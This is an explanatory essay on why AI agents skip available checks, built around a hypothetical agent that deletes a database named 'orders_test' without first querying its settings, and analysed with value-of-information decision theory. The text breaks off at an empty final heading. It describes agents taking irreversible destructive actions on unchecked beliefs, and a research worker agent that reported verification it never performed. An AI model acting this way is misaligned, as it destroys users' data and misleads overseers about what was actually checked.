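# When AI agents skip available verification and act on their priors

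## What does it mean for an AI agent to skip a check?

An AI agent skips a check when it relies on a belief without checking it, even though it had the means to. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, for example to search the web, run code, read a company's files, send an email or delete a record. Skipping a check may lead to a wrong sentence in an answer, or to lost data. An agent whose job is to judge another AI system may give a verdict on work it never looked at.

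In a hypothetical case, a developer at an online shop asks an agent to delete the test database, a copy that programmers use to avoid experimenting on real orders. The agent lists the databases on the server and finds one named `orders_test`. Every database at this shop has a settings table with an entry that reads either "test" or "production" (the live system that customers use). A single query would return that entry in under a second and change nothing. The agent deletes `orders_test` without running the query and reports that the test database is gone.

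### How an agent acts

The model does not access the database directly. According to *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result is returned to the conversation. This round trip is called a tool call. For the settings query, the request would name a database tool and include the text of the query, and the result, "test" or "production", would be in the conversation before the model wrote anything further. The deletion is also a tool call. The mechanism does not require the query to come first, since both requests have the same form and the model picks which one to emit. By default, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude determines at each turn whether to call a tool or respond directly, though developers can steer that choice with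 instructions or require a call.

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it its tools, prompts and rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the tools together with the code that connects them to the model. A scaffold can remove the model's choice about whether to check. The shop's engineers could write one that blocks every deletion until a query on the same database has returned "test", or they could accidentally leave out the query tool. For this reason, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

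A trajectory, also called a transcript or trace, is the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results during a task. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of things when the task ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. If the shop's developer reads only the agent's final message, she is told that the test database is gone. She would see from the trajectory that the agent ran no query before the deletion. To learn which data it actually destroyed, she would have to inspect what is left on the server.

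An agent can check before or after it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works in a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For a file edit, verifying afterwards is often enough, because the software saves a copy of each file before the model edits it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, those copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases. In the shop's case, the query is therefore useful only before the deletion, which leaves nothing to query.

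### Where the belief comes from

The agent's prior is what the model believes before it checks, where "believes" means that it writes and acts as if something were so. Most of the prior comes from training. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it acquires a broad base of information. In post-training, developers refine the model further, partly with chosen examples and partly with rewards for good output. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The knowledge held in the weights after training is called parametric, or sometimes intrinsic, knowledge. Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that it can be incomplete or out of date.

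The shop's agent has a decent prior that a database with "test" in its name is disposable, since its training text presumably contained a great many such databases and most of them were. But its weights can't contain the details of how this particular shop set up this particular server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that training data stops at a cutoff date and that general-purpose models lack deep knowledge of private material such as a company's own code and internal documents. Suppose that last spring an engineer launched the shop in a hurry from `orders_test`, and nobody renamed it. A larger model with a better memory of public text wouldn't know this either.

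An agent may also use its priors to fill in details that a user left out. Anthropic gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks only "What's the weather?", Claude, particularly the mid-sized Sonnet model, might call the tool with "New York, NY". Even though the model called a tool, it skipped a check, because it could have asked the user where they were.

### Available checks and unsupported claims

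A check, or verification, is an action the agent takes to learn whether a belief is true before relying on it. A check is available if the agent has the tools, permission and time to make it. The settings query is available because the agent has a database tool, its login lets it read the table, and the developer can spare a second. If the login allowed deletions but not reading, the query would not be available. Asking the developer whether `orders_test` is the one she means would also be an available check, if she is at her desk.

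An action tests a belief only if its result could differ depending on whether the belief is true. Listing the databases a second time would not test whether `orders_test` holds practice data, because the agent would see the same name even if the database held this morning's orders. The settings query is a real test because its result could differ. The number of tool calls in a trajectory is therefore a poor measure of how much the agent has verified.

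An unsupported claim is a claim stated as settled although the evidence the agent has seen leaves it open, whether or not it turns out true. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gives a version of this definition precise enough for a program to apply. Take everything the agent has seen, call it *E*, and one missing fact that could have several values. Put in each possible value *v* in turn and work out the correct answer, *A*(*E*, *v*). If two possible values *v* and *v′* exist for which

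*A*(*E*, *v*) ≠ *A*(*E*, *v′*),

then the evidence leaves the question open, and an agent that declares it settled has made an unsupported claim. With "test" in the settings table, the correct answer is to delete `orders_test`. With "production" it is to leave the database alone. The answers differ, so the agent's claim was unsupported, and one can establish this without ever finding out what the entry said.

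Bronder wrote the rule for small artificial puzzles in which someone can list every value that the missing fact might take. Applied unchanged to a real server, the rule would be too strict. Almost anything about a server could conceivably be otherwise (even the settings entry could be wrong), so every claim would count as unsupported. Outside puzzles, evidence comes in degrees, and it makes more sense to check whether a claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The name `orders_test` supports "this is probably the test database" but not "this is the test database". Bronder similarly describes the goal as matching the strength of the final action to the available evidence. A deletion can't be hedged, so an agent that deletes the database has acted on the stronger claim, however cautiously it words its report.

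### Right by luck

If `orders_test` was the test database after all, the developer gets what she asked for and nobody loses anything, but the claim was still unsupported when the agent acted on it.

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants without having it overhauled. The ship sinks. Clifford argues that the owner would be "not one jot" less guilty if it had arrived safely, because what matters is whether he had a right to his belief on the evidence before him. Whether or not a program can be guilty, the same distinction applies to an AI agent. Whether its claim is supported depends on what the agent had seen when it made the claim, so a claim can be correct and still unsupported.

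Clifford also considers the reply that the shipowner's belief was innocent and only his action was wrong, since he could have felt certain that his ship was sound and still had it examined. Clifford thinks this reply is incomplete but accepts it as far as it goes, because even a man who cannot think otherwise can still choose what to do. Likewise, however strongly training inclines an agent's model to read `orders_test` as a practice copy, the agent can still run the query.

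An agent that skips a check can still be right by luck, which makes skipped checks harder to measure. Bronder builds tasks in pairs that look identical to the model and differ only in a hidden value, so the same unsupported answer is right in one and wrong in the other. The equivalent here would be two shops whose servers look the same until someone reads the settings table, where deleting `orders_test` is correct only at the first shop. An agent that never runs the query will delete `orders_test` at both, and an examiner who tested it only at the first would score it as correct.

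Two agents can get the same accuracy score even if only one of them checks before acting. Suppose each gets 100 deletion requests, and the item's name is accurate in 95 of them. One agent never queries, always deletes, and is right 95 times. The other queries every time but misreads the result in five cases, so it is also right 95 times. When the first agent is right, its final message may be identical to a careful agent's. To tell the agents apart, an examiner has to read the trajectories or write a test in which names are misleading more often.

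### Other faults that can look the same

If the shop's live orders vanish, the agent may have skipped a check, but other faults can cause the same loss and need different fixes.

| Fault | In the shop | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an available check | The agent could run the query and deletes `orders_test` without it. | A deletion with no query before it |
| Having no tool that could settle the question | The agent's login cannot read the settings table, nobody is there to ask, and the agent deletes anyway. | A deletion with no query before it, and no means of making one |
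| Checking and ignoring the result | The query returns "production" and the agent deletes the database all the same. | A query whose result contradicts the deletion |
| Checking with a tool that returns something false | The query returns "test" because an engineer once copied the settings table from an old server. | A query whose result agrees with the deletion |
| Reporting a check that never ran | The agent deletes without a query, then writes that it confirmed the setting first. | A sentence about a query, and no query |

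*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses similar labels for tests of tool use. One is for a model that makes no valid call, another for a model that makes the call but doesn't use the returned data, and a third for a model that adds invented data to what came back. Soni separates these cases because they can look alike when a test scores only the final answer.

If an agent lacks the tool it needs for a check, the fault lies first with whoever built the scaffold. The agent is also at fault if it deletes the database anyway, because it could have stopped and reported that it had no way to check. It has then made an unsupported claim without skipping an available check, which is one reason to keep the two terms separate.

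False tool results are the hardest of these to spot, because the agent did check and the evidence it saw supported its claim. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) treats corrupted tool output as a separate source of failure from problems with the tool's interface or the user's request. Whether the agent should have doubted the result depends on what else it had seen. For example, if an entry reads "test" but the database has ten thousand orders from the past hour, the agent should check again.

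A false report that a check was run usually accompanies a skipped check and makes it worse, because a developer who reads that the agent confirmed a setting has less reason to look for herself. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a case from a research system in which a main agent delegates tasks to a worker agent. The worker reported a comprehensive search and presented a candidate as a verified match, but the visible trajectory contained no corresponding tool calls. The main agent then adopted the claim and added further details as if it had confirmed those too. According to the annotation note, the candidate may be correct, and the only problem is the missing evidence.

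### Checking too much

An agent should not check everything. Tool overuse means calling a tool for something the model could reliably do without it. If the developer asks what the command `DROP DATABASE` does and the agent searches the web first, she waits longer and pays more for an answer the model could have given at once. Anthropic lists translation, summarization and general-knowledge questions in its documentation as work that needs no tool, and notes that every call adds at least one round trip. Bronder adds that when the visible information is already complete, another call can introduce risk as well as waste time. Even Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe on insufficient evidence, conceded that nobody can personally test a hundredth of what they rely on, and that duty often requires acting on probabilities.

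Anthropic encountered both faults, searching too little and searching too much, when it built tests for web search in its chat product. The model was supposed to search for the weather but answer "who founded Apple?" from what it already knew. The company warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should might end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's own team revised the prompts and the tests many times to find a balance.

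How much an agent should check depends on the model, and on how much harm a mistake would do compared with the effort of checking. Tool necessity means whether a given model needs a tool to answer a given question reliably. A small model may have to look up a date that a larger one can recall, so a search that is necessary for the small model would be overuse for the larger one. But the entry in the shop's settings table was never in any model's training data, so even the most capable model has to run the query or ask someone.

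## When is a check worth its cost?

Decision theorists measure what a check is worth by how much better the agent expects to do if it checks before choosing than if it chooses now. They call this the value of information. If it is greater than the cost of checking, the agent should check. Otherwise it should take the action that looks best given what it already knows.

The calculation uses the agent's credence, the probability it assigns to its belief, and a utility for each outcome, a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act that gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 5 with probability 0.2 has an expected utility of 8 − 1 = 7.

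### Tasting the grapes

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the theory in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). He illustrates it with a shopper who can buy up to three pounds of grapes at a grocery store. From their appearance, she thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the grapes are poor, a 1/2 chance that they are fair and a 1/4 chance that they are excellent.

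| Pounds bought | If poor | If fair | If excellent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

If she has to decide on the spot, she should buy one pound, for an expected utility of 1. But suppose the grocer invites her to eat a few first. Savage gives the tasting five possible results, from discouraging to very encouraging, and each would change her probabilities differently. Her best plan is to buy nothing after the worst result, one pound after either of the next two, two pounds after the fourth and three after the best. This plan has an expected utility of about 1.26, so she should pay up to 0.26 for the tasting. If she could see the quality directly, her expected utility would be 2, so perfect information would be worth 1.

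After two of the five possible results, she buys one pound, which she would have bought anyway. There is a 46% chance that she gets one of these two results and gains nothing from the tasting. All of the tasting's value comes from the results that change what she does. Similarly, an agent that will delete a database whatever the settings query returns gains nothing from the query, even if the query is accurate.

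For an agent that can choose among acts *a*, and a check with possible results *e*, the general formula is

value of the check = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*).

The sum runs over the possible results, and each "max" picks the best available act. EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility the agent would assign to *a* after seeing the result *e*. The part before the minus sign is the agent's expected utility if it checks before choosing, and the part after it is its expected utility if it chooses now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Value of Information* for an AI agent deciding whether to ask its user a question. They credit the idea to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

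### Why free evidence doesn't hurt, on average

This formula never gives a negative value. Philosophers usually call this result Good's theorem, after a note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are betting on a horse and consider only that the champion jockey will ride it. You can work out a correct probability of winning given that fact. Someone who considers many more facts will get a different probability, which is also correct given those facts. Why should you prefer to bet using the second probability?

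Good's answer was that you expect to do at least as well by it. The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the agent chooses now. It picks the act with the highest expected utility. Call that act *b*.
2. The expected utility of *b* is already an average over the results the check might have: EU(*b*) = Σ P(*e*) × EU(*b* | *e*). The agent hasn't seen the result, but its present credence is the average of the credences it might end up with, weighted by how likely each result is.
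3. Suppose the agent looks first. After any result *e*, it picks the act that is best given *e*. It could still pick *b*, so the act it picks is at least as good as *b*: max EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ EU(*b* | *e*).
4. Multiply both sides by P(*e*) and add up over all the results. The left side becomes the expected utility of looking first, and the right side becomes the expected utility of choosing now.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, compares an agent that chooses now with one that looks first. The first gets the highest average payoff that any single act offers. The second can pick the best act after each result, so it gets the average of those best payoffs, which is always at least as large. Looking first is strictly better if even one possible result would make the agent strictly prefer a different act from the one it would choose now, and otherwise the two are equal.

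Several people found the theorem before Good did. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, left among his papers a two-page proof, later published as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. Savage also has the theorem, and gives the shortest explanation of it, that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

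Good also treated evidence one already has as a record, and consulting that record as another observation, so the theorem applies to that too. This matters for AI agents because the answer is often already in their conversation. If a tool returned the shop's settings table an hour ago, going back to read it takes almost no effort.

The theorem is about expectations, so looking can still turn out badly in a particular case. For example, a false alarm can lead an agent to abandon an act that would have gone fine. The theorem also assumes that the agent will revise its credence correctly and then choose the best act, and that looking doesn't itself change what the acts are worth. Schwarz points out that reading a plot summary before choosing a crime novel breaks that last assumption, although Wheeler notes that defenders of the theorem usually attribute such cases to a hidden cost of learning.

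### A deletion at 95% confidence

The agent at the online shop was about to delete `orders_test` because of its name. Suppose deleting it gains 100 if it is the test database and loses 1,000 if it holds the shop's live orders, while leaving it alone is worth 0. Names like this one are accurate 95% of the time, and the agent is 95% confident that this one is.

If the agent deletes the database now, its expected utility is

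0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45.

This is better than 0, so an agent with no way of looking should go ahead. Now suppose that it can query the settings table first, and that the table is never wrong. If the entry reads "test", it deletes the database and gains 100. If the entry reads "production", it leaves the database alone and gets 0. Before running the query, it expects

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95.

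The query is therefore worth 95 − 45 = 50, before subtracting its cost. All of that value comes from the 5% of cases in which the entry reads "production" and the agent avoids losing 1,000. In the other 95%, the query doesn't change what the agent does, so it looks like a waste of time to an observer.

Savage calls a check like this one "definitive" because it leaves no doubt about how any of the acts would turn out. He suggests that many everyday observations are definitive, such as Old Mother Hubbard looking in her cupboard. A definitive check is worth at least as much as any other, so at this credence and with these stakes, no check is worth more than 50 to the agent.

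The value of a check also differs from the amount of uncertainty it removes. A query that settles a belief held with 95% confidence removes about 0.29 bits of uncertainty on average. It removes the same amount if a wrong deletion would lose 10 instead of 1,000, but then it is worth only 0.5. Dong and colleagues raise this objection to agents that decide when to ask based only on how unsure they are.

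### When the check itself can be wrong

Most checks are less reliable than the settings query. Suppose that the agent can't read the settings table, but it can run a script that looks for orders from the past hour and flags the database if it finds any. The script catches 80% of live databases and misses the rest, because some hours are quiet. It also wrongly flags 5% of test databases, because programmers sometimes load them with fresh sample orders. In 10,000 such deletions, the numbers would be:

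| | Script flags it | Script finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live database (the agent's belief is wrong) | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Test database (the agent's belief is right) | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

If the agent deletes only when the script finds nothing, it gains 100 in 9,025 cases and loses 1,000 in 100 cases. That averages 90.25 − 10 = 80.25 per case. Without the script, it would average 45, so the script is worth 35.25 per case.

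This figure assumes that the agent should obey the script both ways, which one can confirm with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For a flagged database, the probability that it is live is

P(live | flag) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.0875 ≈ 0.457.

Deleting the database would have an expected utility of about 54 − 457 = −403, so the agent should leave it alone. If the script finds nothing, the probability that the database is live falls to 0.01 / 0.9125, or about 1.1%. Deleting it then has an expected utility of about 98.9 − 11.0 = 87.9, so the agent should go ahead.

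After a flag, there is still a 54% chance that the database is only a test copy. An agent that deletes the database because its original belief is still probably true will lose 403 on average. With these stakes, deletion makes sense only if the agent is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that the database is a test copy, so an agent should sometimes heed a warning even when it is probably wrong.

The 35.25 is also the script's average savings minus its average losses. The script catches errors in 0.05 × 0.8 of all cases, saving 1,000 each time, which averages 40 per case. It mistakenly blocks 0.95 × 0.05 of all cases, forgoing 100 each time, which averages 4.75 per case.

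Suppose the agent could run a second script that is just as good as the first and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If the first script raised a flag, the agent shouldn't bother with the second, because even if it found nothing, the evidence wouldn't be strong enough to justify deleting. If the first result was clean, the second script is worth about 3.8, roughly a tenth of what the first was worth, so it makes sense only if it takes little effort to run. Running the same script again a moment later is worth almost nothing, since it will most likely repeat any mistake it made.

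### Which of two checks is better?

Sometimes one check is better than another for every possible purpose. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls an experiment α more informative than an experiment β if, for any decision, α can achieve every level of expected loss that β can. He showed that this holds whenever one can imitate β by randomly scrambling some of α's results, and he proved the converse for yes-or-no questions. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, adds that one can describe comparisons for such questions in terms of the two kinds of error, which here are missed live databases and false alarms.

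Suppose a sloppier script catches 60% of live databases and wrongly flags 10% of test ones. Randomly discarding about 27% of the original script's flags and randomly flagging one in fifteen of its clean results would produce the same rates. If the two scripts cost the same, no agent has a reason to prefer the sloppier one, whatever the stakes.

A more sensitive script, which catches 95% of live databases but wrongly flags 20% of test ones, can be better or worse than the original depending on the stakes. With the stakes above, it is worth 28.5, less than the original's 35.25, because it blocks so many harmless deletions. If the loss from deleting a live database rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the agent's default becomes to leave the database alone. A clean result from the original script, with its 1.1% chance of error, isn't enough to justify deleting it, so that script is worth nothing. The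 more sensitive script is worth 51 because it rarely lets a live database through. A developer choosing a check for an agent therefore has to know what the agent will use it for.

### The rule for skipping

So far the checks have been free. When they have costs, Savage says the agent should pick the check with the largest value minus expected cost. One of the options he allows is the "null observation", which means observing nothing. He counts anything a person would rather avoid as a cost, including money and trouble. The cost can even be negative, as when a cook enjoys tasting the broth. For an AI agent, the cost is usually delay, computing time and the user's patience.

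A simple rule follows for definitive checks. Let *p* be the agent's credence that its belief is right, *G* the gain from acting if it is, *L* the loss from acting if it isn't, and *c* the cost of the check. Not acting is worth 0. Suppose that the agent would act if it couldn't look:

- Acting now is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.
- Looking first is worth *pG*, before the cost.
- The difference is (1 − *p*)*L*.

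So an agent whose default is to act should skip a definitive check only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*,

or in words, if the chance of error times the loss is below the cost of the check. The gain has dropped out. Once acting is the default, the agent collects *G* either way when it is right, so a large reward for success is no reason to skip the check (unless the check would delay the reward, in which case the delay belongs in *c*).

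If the agent would hold back by default, the check is valuable because it might show that acting is safe. It is then worth *pG*, and the agent should skip it only if *pG* is below *c*.

The table below keeps the gain at 100 and the cost of the check at 1, and varies the loss.

| Loss if wrong | Acting blind beats not acting above | The check is not worth 1 above | Value of the check at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
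| 10 | 9.1% | 90% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 99% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.999% | 95 |

An agent that is 95% sure should skip the check if the loss is 10 and make it in the other three cases. So giving an agent a single confidence threshold for acting doesn't work. Dong and colleagues call such thresholds brittle because developers have to tune them by hand for each task and cost.

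An agent needs to be very confident to justify skipping an easy check that could prevent a serious mistake. If the mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as the effort of checking, the agent needs to be more than 99.9% sure. A guess based on a name seems unlikely to justify that much confidence. Even a long record of success might not be enough, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of error on each deletion would still have a 37% chance of getting through its first thousand without a mistake.

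### Acts that cannot be undone

The loss *L* depends heavily on whether the act is reversible. Suppose the shop keeps a complete backup, so *L* is 10 instead of 1,000, counting both the work of restoring the live database and the disruption. The settings query is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the query's cost is 1, the agent should delete without running it and let someone restore the data in the rare cases when the agent is wrong. The same reasoning applies to edits to files that the software has already copied.

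But the loss is only 10 if somebody notices the mistake before the backup is overwritten. Someone still has to check whether the right database was deleted, but the backup makes it safe to do that later.

An irreversible act also removes the chance to use what one learns later. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher as a theory that assigns value to keeping options open until more information arrives. Suppose the shop's agent can't read the settings table, and the developer who could confirm the name is out until tomorrow. Waiting a day costs 5. If the agent waits, it can expect 95 − 5 = 90, twice the 45 it would expect from deleting now. Deleting today would be better only if the delay cost more than 50. So an agent with no check available should not always act on its best guess, even if doing so has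 positive expected utility.

### The overconfident agent

All of these calculations use the agent's own credence, and the credence may be wrong. Suppose that the agent is 99.95% sure that `orders_test` is the test database, although beliefs like this one are in fact right only 95% of the time. The settings query costs 1. By the agent's lights, it is worth

0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5,

so the agent skips it. The query is in fact worth 50, or 49 after its cost. The agent expects 99.45 from each deletion and actually gets 45 on average, when it could have had 94. It has followed the rule correctly every time, and it forgoes 49 per case.

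An agent can't tell that it is mistaken by calculating whether a check is worth its cost. A check is most useful to an agent that is confident and mistaken, but the more confident the agent is, the less it expects to learn from checking. So it skips the check and misses the evidence that would have made it less confident.

Overconfidence does more harm when the check is imperfect. If this agent runs the script that looks for recent orders and the script flags the database, the agent raises its estimate of the chance that the database is live from 0.05% to about 0.8%, and deletes it anyway. For any agent that is more than about 99.4% sure, the script has no value, even if running it takes no effort, because neither result would change what the agent does. Making the overconfident agent run the script would add a check to the trajectory but save no databases, even though the actual chance that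 a flagged database is live is 46%.

Milder overconfidence does less damage. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 95% sure values the settings query at 10 instead of 50, and still runs it. If the query costs 1, overconfidence changes the decision only once the agent's credence passes 99.9%. So under this theory, an agent that skips a one-second query before deleting a database is either extremely confident or greatly underestimates the loss. A third possibility is that the agent isn't weighing anything and is doing what agents in its training data tended to do.

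An underconfident agent has the opposite fault. Suppose its beliefs are right 99.95% of the time, but it is only 95% sure of them. It runs a query that costs 1 and is actually worth 0.5, so it wastes 0.5 per case, about a hundredth of what the overconfident agent forgoes. The difference depends on the query's low cost. If the query cost 40, the overconfident agent would forgo only 10 per case, while the underconfident one would waste 39.5, so underconfidence can be the worse fault when a check costs a lot.

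Bayes' rule can't lower a probability of 1, whatever the evidence, so a check is worth nothing to an agent that is certain. Savage leaves such cases out of his analysis because he considers them "neither typical nor interesting". An agent that is merely close to certain needs a correction from outside the calculation, such as a record of how often beliefs of this kind have been right. If someone keeps count of the mistakes, even a short record can expose a large error. An agent that is actually wrong about one database in twenty has only about a 0.6% chance of making a hundred deletions without a mistake.

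## When can it be rational not to look?

Good's theorem rests on premises that can fail. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists the main ones: the agent maximizes expected utility and revises its credence correctly, and looking is free and has no side effects that matter to the decision. Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) adds that whatever the agent learns must be true and must come from a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which is correct.

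### Evidence too weak to matter

Even if all of these premises hold, free evidence can be worth exactly nothing. The shop's agent is 95% sure that `orders_test` is a test database and, with 100 to gain and 1,000 to lose, needs to be about 91% sure to delete it. Suppose its only check is a script that flags 30% of live databases but also 20% of test ones. After a flag, its credence should be

P(test | flag) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.3) = 0.19 / 0.205 ≈ 0.927.

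That is still above 91%, so the agent should go ahead. After a clean result its credence rises to about 95.6%, and it should still go ahead. The script can't change the decision, so the agent should skip it if running it takes any effort. With these stakes, a flag would change the decision only if it were more than 1.9 times as likely for a live database as for a test one, and here it is 1.5 times as likely.

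The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general version of this point in 1984. Whitmeyer (2024) explains the idea behind it in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. If an agent has only a few acts worth considering, each one is best over a range of credences. When the agent's credence is well inside one of those ranges, the agent gains nothing from evidence that barely moves that credence.

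Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, note that if a little information is worth nothing and a lot is worth something, the returns must increase somewhere in between. For example, if the agent ran two copies of the weak script whose mistakes were unrelated, and both raised a flag, its credence would fall to about 89% and it would leave the database alone. The two checks are worth 0.7 together but 0 individually, so an agent that considers checks one at a time would run neither.

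Whitmeyer objects that the result depends on how one measures information. He measures it by how far the evidence moves the agent's credence on average, and he assumes that the agent gets the most useful evidence of any given amount. Then even a tiny amount has some value. For example, a script might catch only 1% of live databases but never flag a test one. It would remove about 0.002 bits of uncertainty on average, roughly the same as the weak script, but it would be worth 0.5 because a flag, though rare, proves that the database is live. A check that almost always comes back clean can therefore be worth running.

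### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather have a sure $1,000 than a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $2,000, an 89% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people would rather have a 10% chance of $2,000 than an 11% chance of $1,000. Together, these preferences violate expected utility theory, however much the people value money, because the first choice differs from the second only by adding an 89% chance of $1,000 to both options. But many people find the combination reasonable, since only the first choice offers a way to avoid all risk.

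The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that permits it. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, describe how it works. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For an act with three possible outcomes, from worst *u*₁ to best *u*₃, the value is

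*u*₁ + *r*(P(at least *u*₂)) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(P(*u*₃)) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂).

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², the improvements count for less and the worst case counts for more.

Suppose the shop's agent follows this theory with *r*(*x*) = *x*², and somebody offers it the weak script for free.

1. Without the script, deleting is worth −1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 = −7.25. The agent leaves the database alone and gets 0.
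2. After a clean result, deleting is worth −1,000 + 0.956² × 1,100 ≈ 5, so the agent deletes. After a flag, it leaves the database alone.
3. Before running the script, the agent can foresee all this. It would lose 1,000 with probability 0.035, get 0 with probability 0.205 and gain 100 with probability 0.76. By its present standards, that is worth −1,000 + 0.965² × 1,000 + 0.76² × 100 ≈ −11.

Since −11 is worse than 0, the agent should decline to run the script. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. Here, the script might find nothing even though the database is live, and the agent might then delete the database. The chance of helpful evidence always makes up for this risk if the agent maximizes expected utility, but it may not if the agent is risk-averse.

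Some critics regard this as a reason to reject the theory. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, instead blames the agent's failure to stick to a plan. A "resolute" agent chooses the best plan in advance and follows it. It could run the script, leave the database alone whatever the result, and get the same 0 as before. Looking only adds to the plans it can choose from, so Ye argues that more evidence is never worse for such an agent, even under Buchak's theory. But following that plan after a clean result means leaving alone a database the agent would now prefer to delete.

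Buchak suggests that avoiding evidence might be sensible in practice but still an intellectual fault. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that her theory doesn't support calling it an intellectual fault, because an agent that cares only about having accurate credences, and is also risk-averse about accuracy, will sometimes prefer not to look. In their example, the agent has a credence of 0.65, and the evidence would move it to either 0.6 or 0.7. They leave open whether this discredits risk aversion or vindicates avoiding evidence.

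### Evidence the agent will misread

An agent may also have reason not to look if it will draw the wrong conclusion. In an example from Pettigrew, your friend has a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask about it, he will say "rose or teal" when it is either of those colors, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can then take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise.

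If you don't ask, the bet has an expected utility of −1/3, so you decline it. If you ask and take his answer at face value, you will think there is a 1/2 chance of teal whatever he says, so you will always accept, which is worse than not asking. But if you also consider why he gave that answer, you will realize that he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. You will then accept only after "rose or teal", and asking raises your expected utility to 1/3. Learning to interpret the evidence is therefore better than avoiding it. Ahmed and Salow credit the economist John Geanakoplos with showing in 1989 that forgetfulness, wishful thinking and stubbornness can make free evidence harmful in similar ways.

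Ahmed and Salow argue that even a flawless reasoner can have this problem. Their example, adapted from Timothy Williamson, is an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighboring directions. If the hand points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, so you think it is probably at an even number. You then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and you lose. If the hand points at an even number, you bet on odd and also lose, so you shouldn't look. Ahmed and Salow argue that you can't avoid the loss by inferring that the hand is at the middle of the three directions, because a glance doesn't tell you exactly which three they are.

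Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that Good's theorem can fail for an agent with imprecise beliefs, whose credence is a range instead of a single number. For example, suppose you can bet on a fair coin, gaining 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails. You accept, because the bet has an expected utility of 0.5. Now somebody shows you a sealed letter containing either the word "heads" or the word "tails". You have no idea which is more likely, so your credence that the word is "heads" is the whole range from 0 to 1.

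Before you bet, she offers to tell you whether the letter matches the coin. If it does, the coin landed heads exactly if the letter says "heads", so your credence in heads spreads to the whole range too. The same happens if it doesn't match. If you are cautious and judge each act by its lowest expected utility in the range, you will then decline the bet whatever she tells you. You can foresee that listening to her would make you decline a bet you now want.

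Grünwald and Halpern conclude in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that agents with this kind of uncertainty sometimes do better to ignore information. Bradley and Steele agree in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that the theorem doesn't carry over, but think the conflict can be resolved. According to Ye, they recommend a different decision rule for agents whose credence is a range, which makes the conflict less severe.

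### Looking that changes the situation

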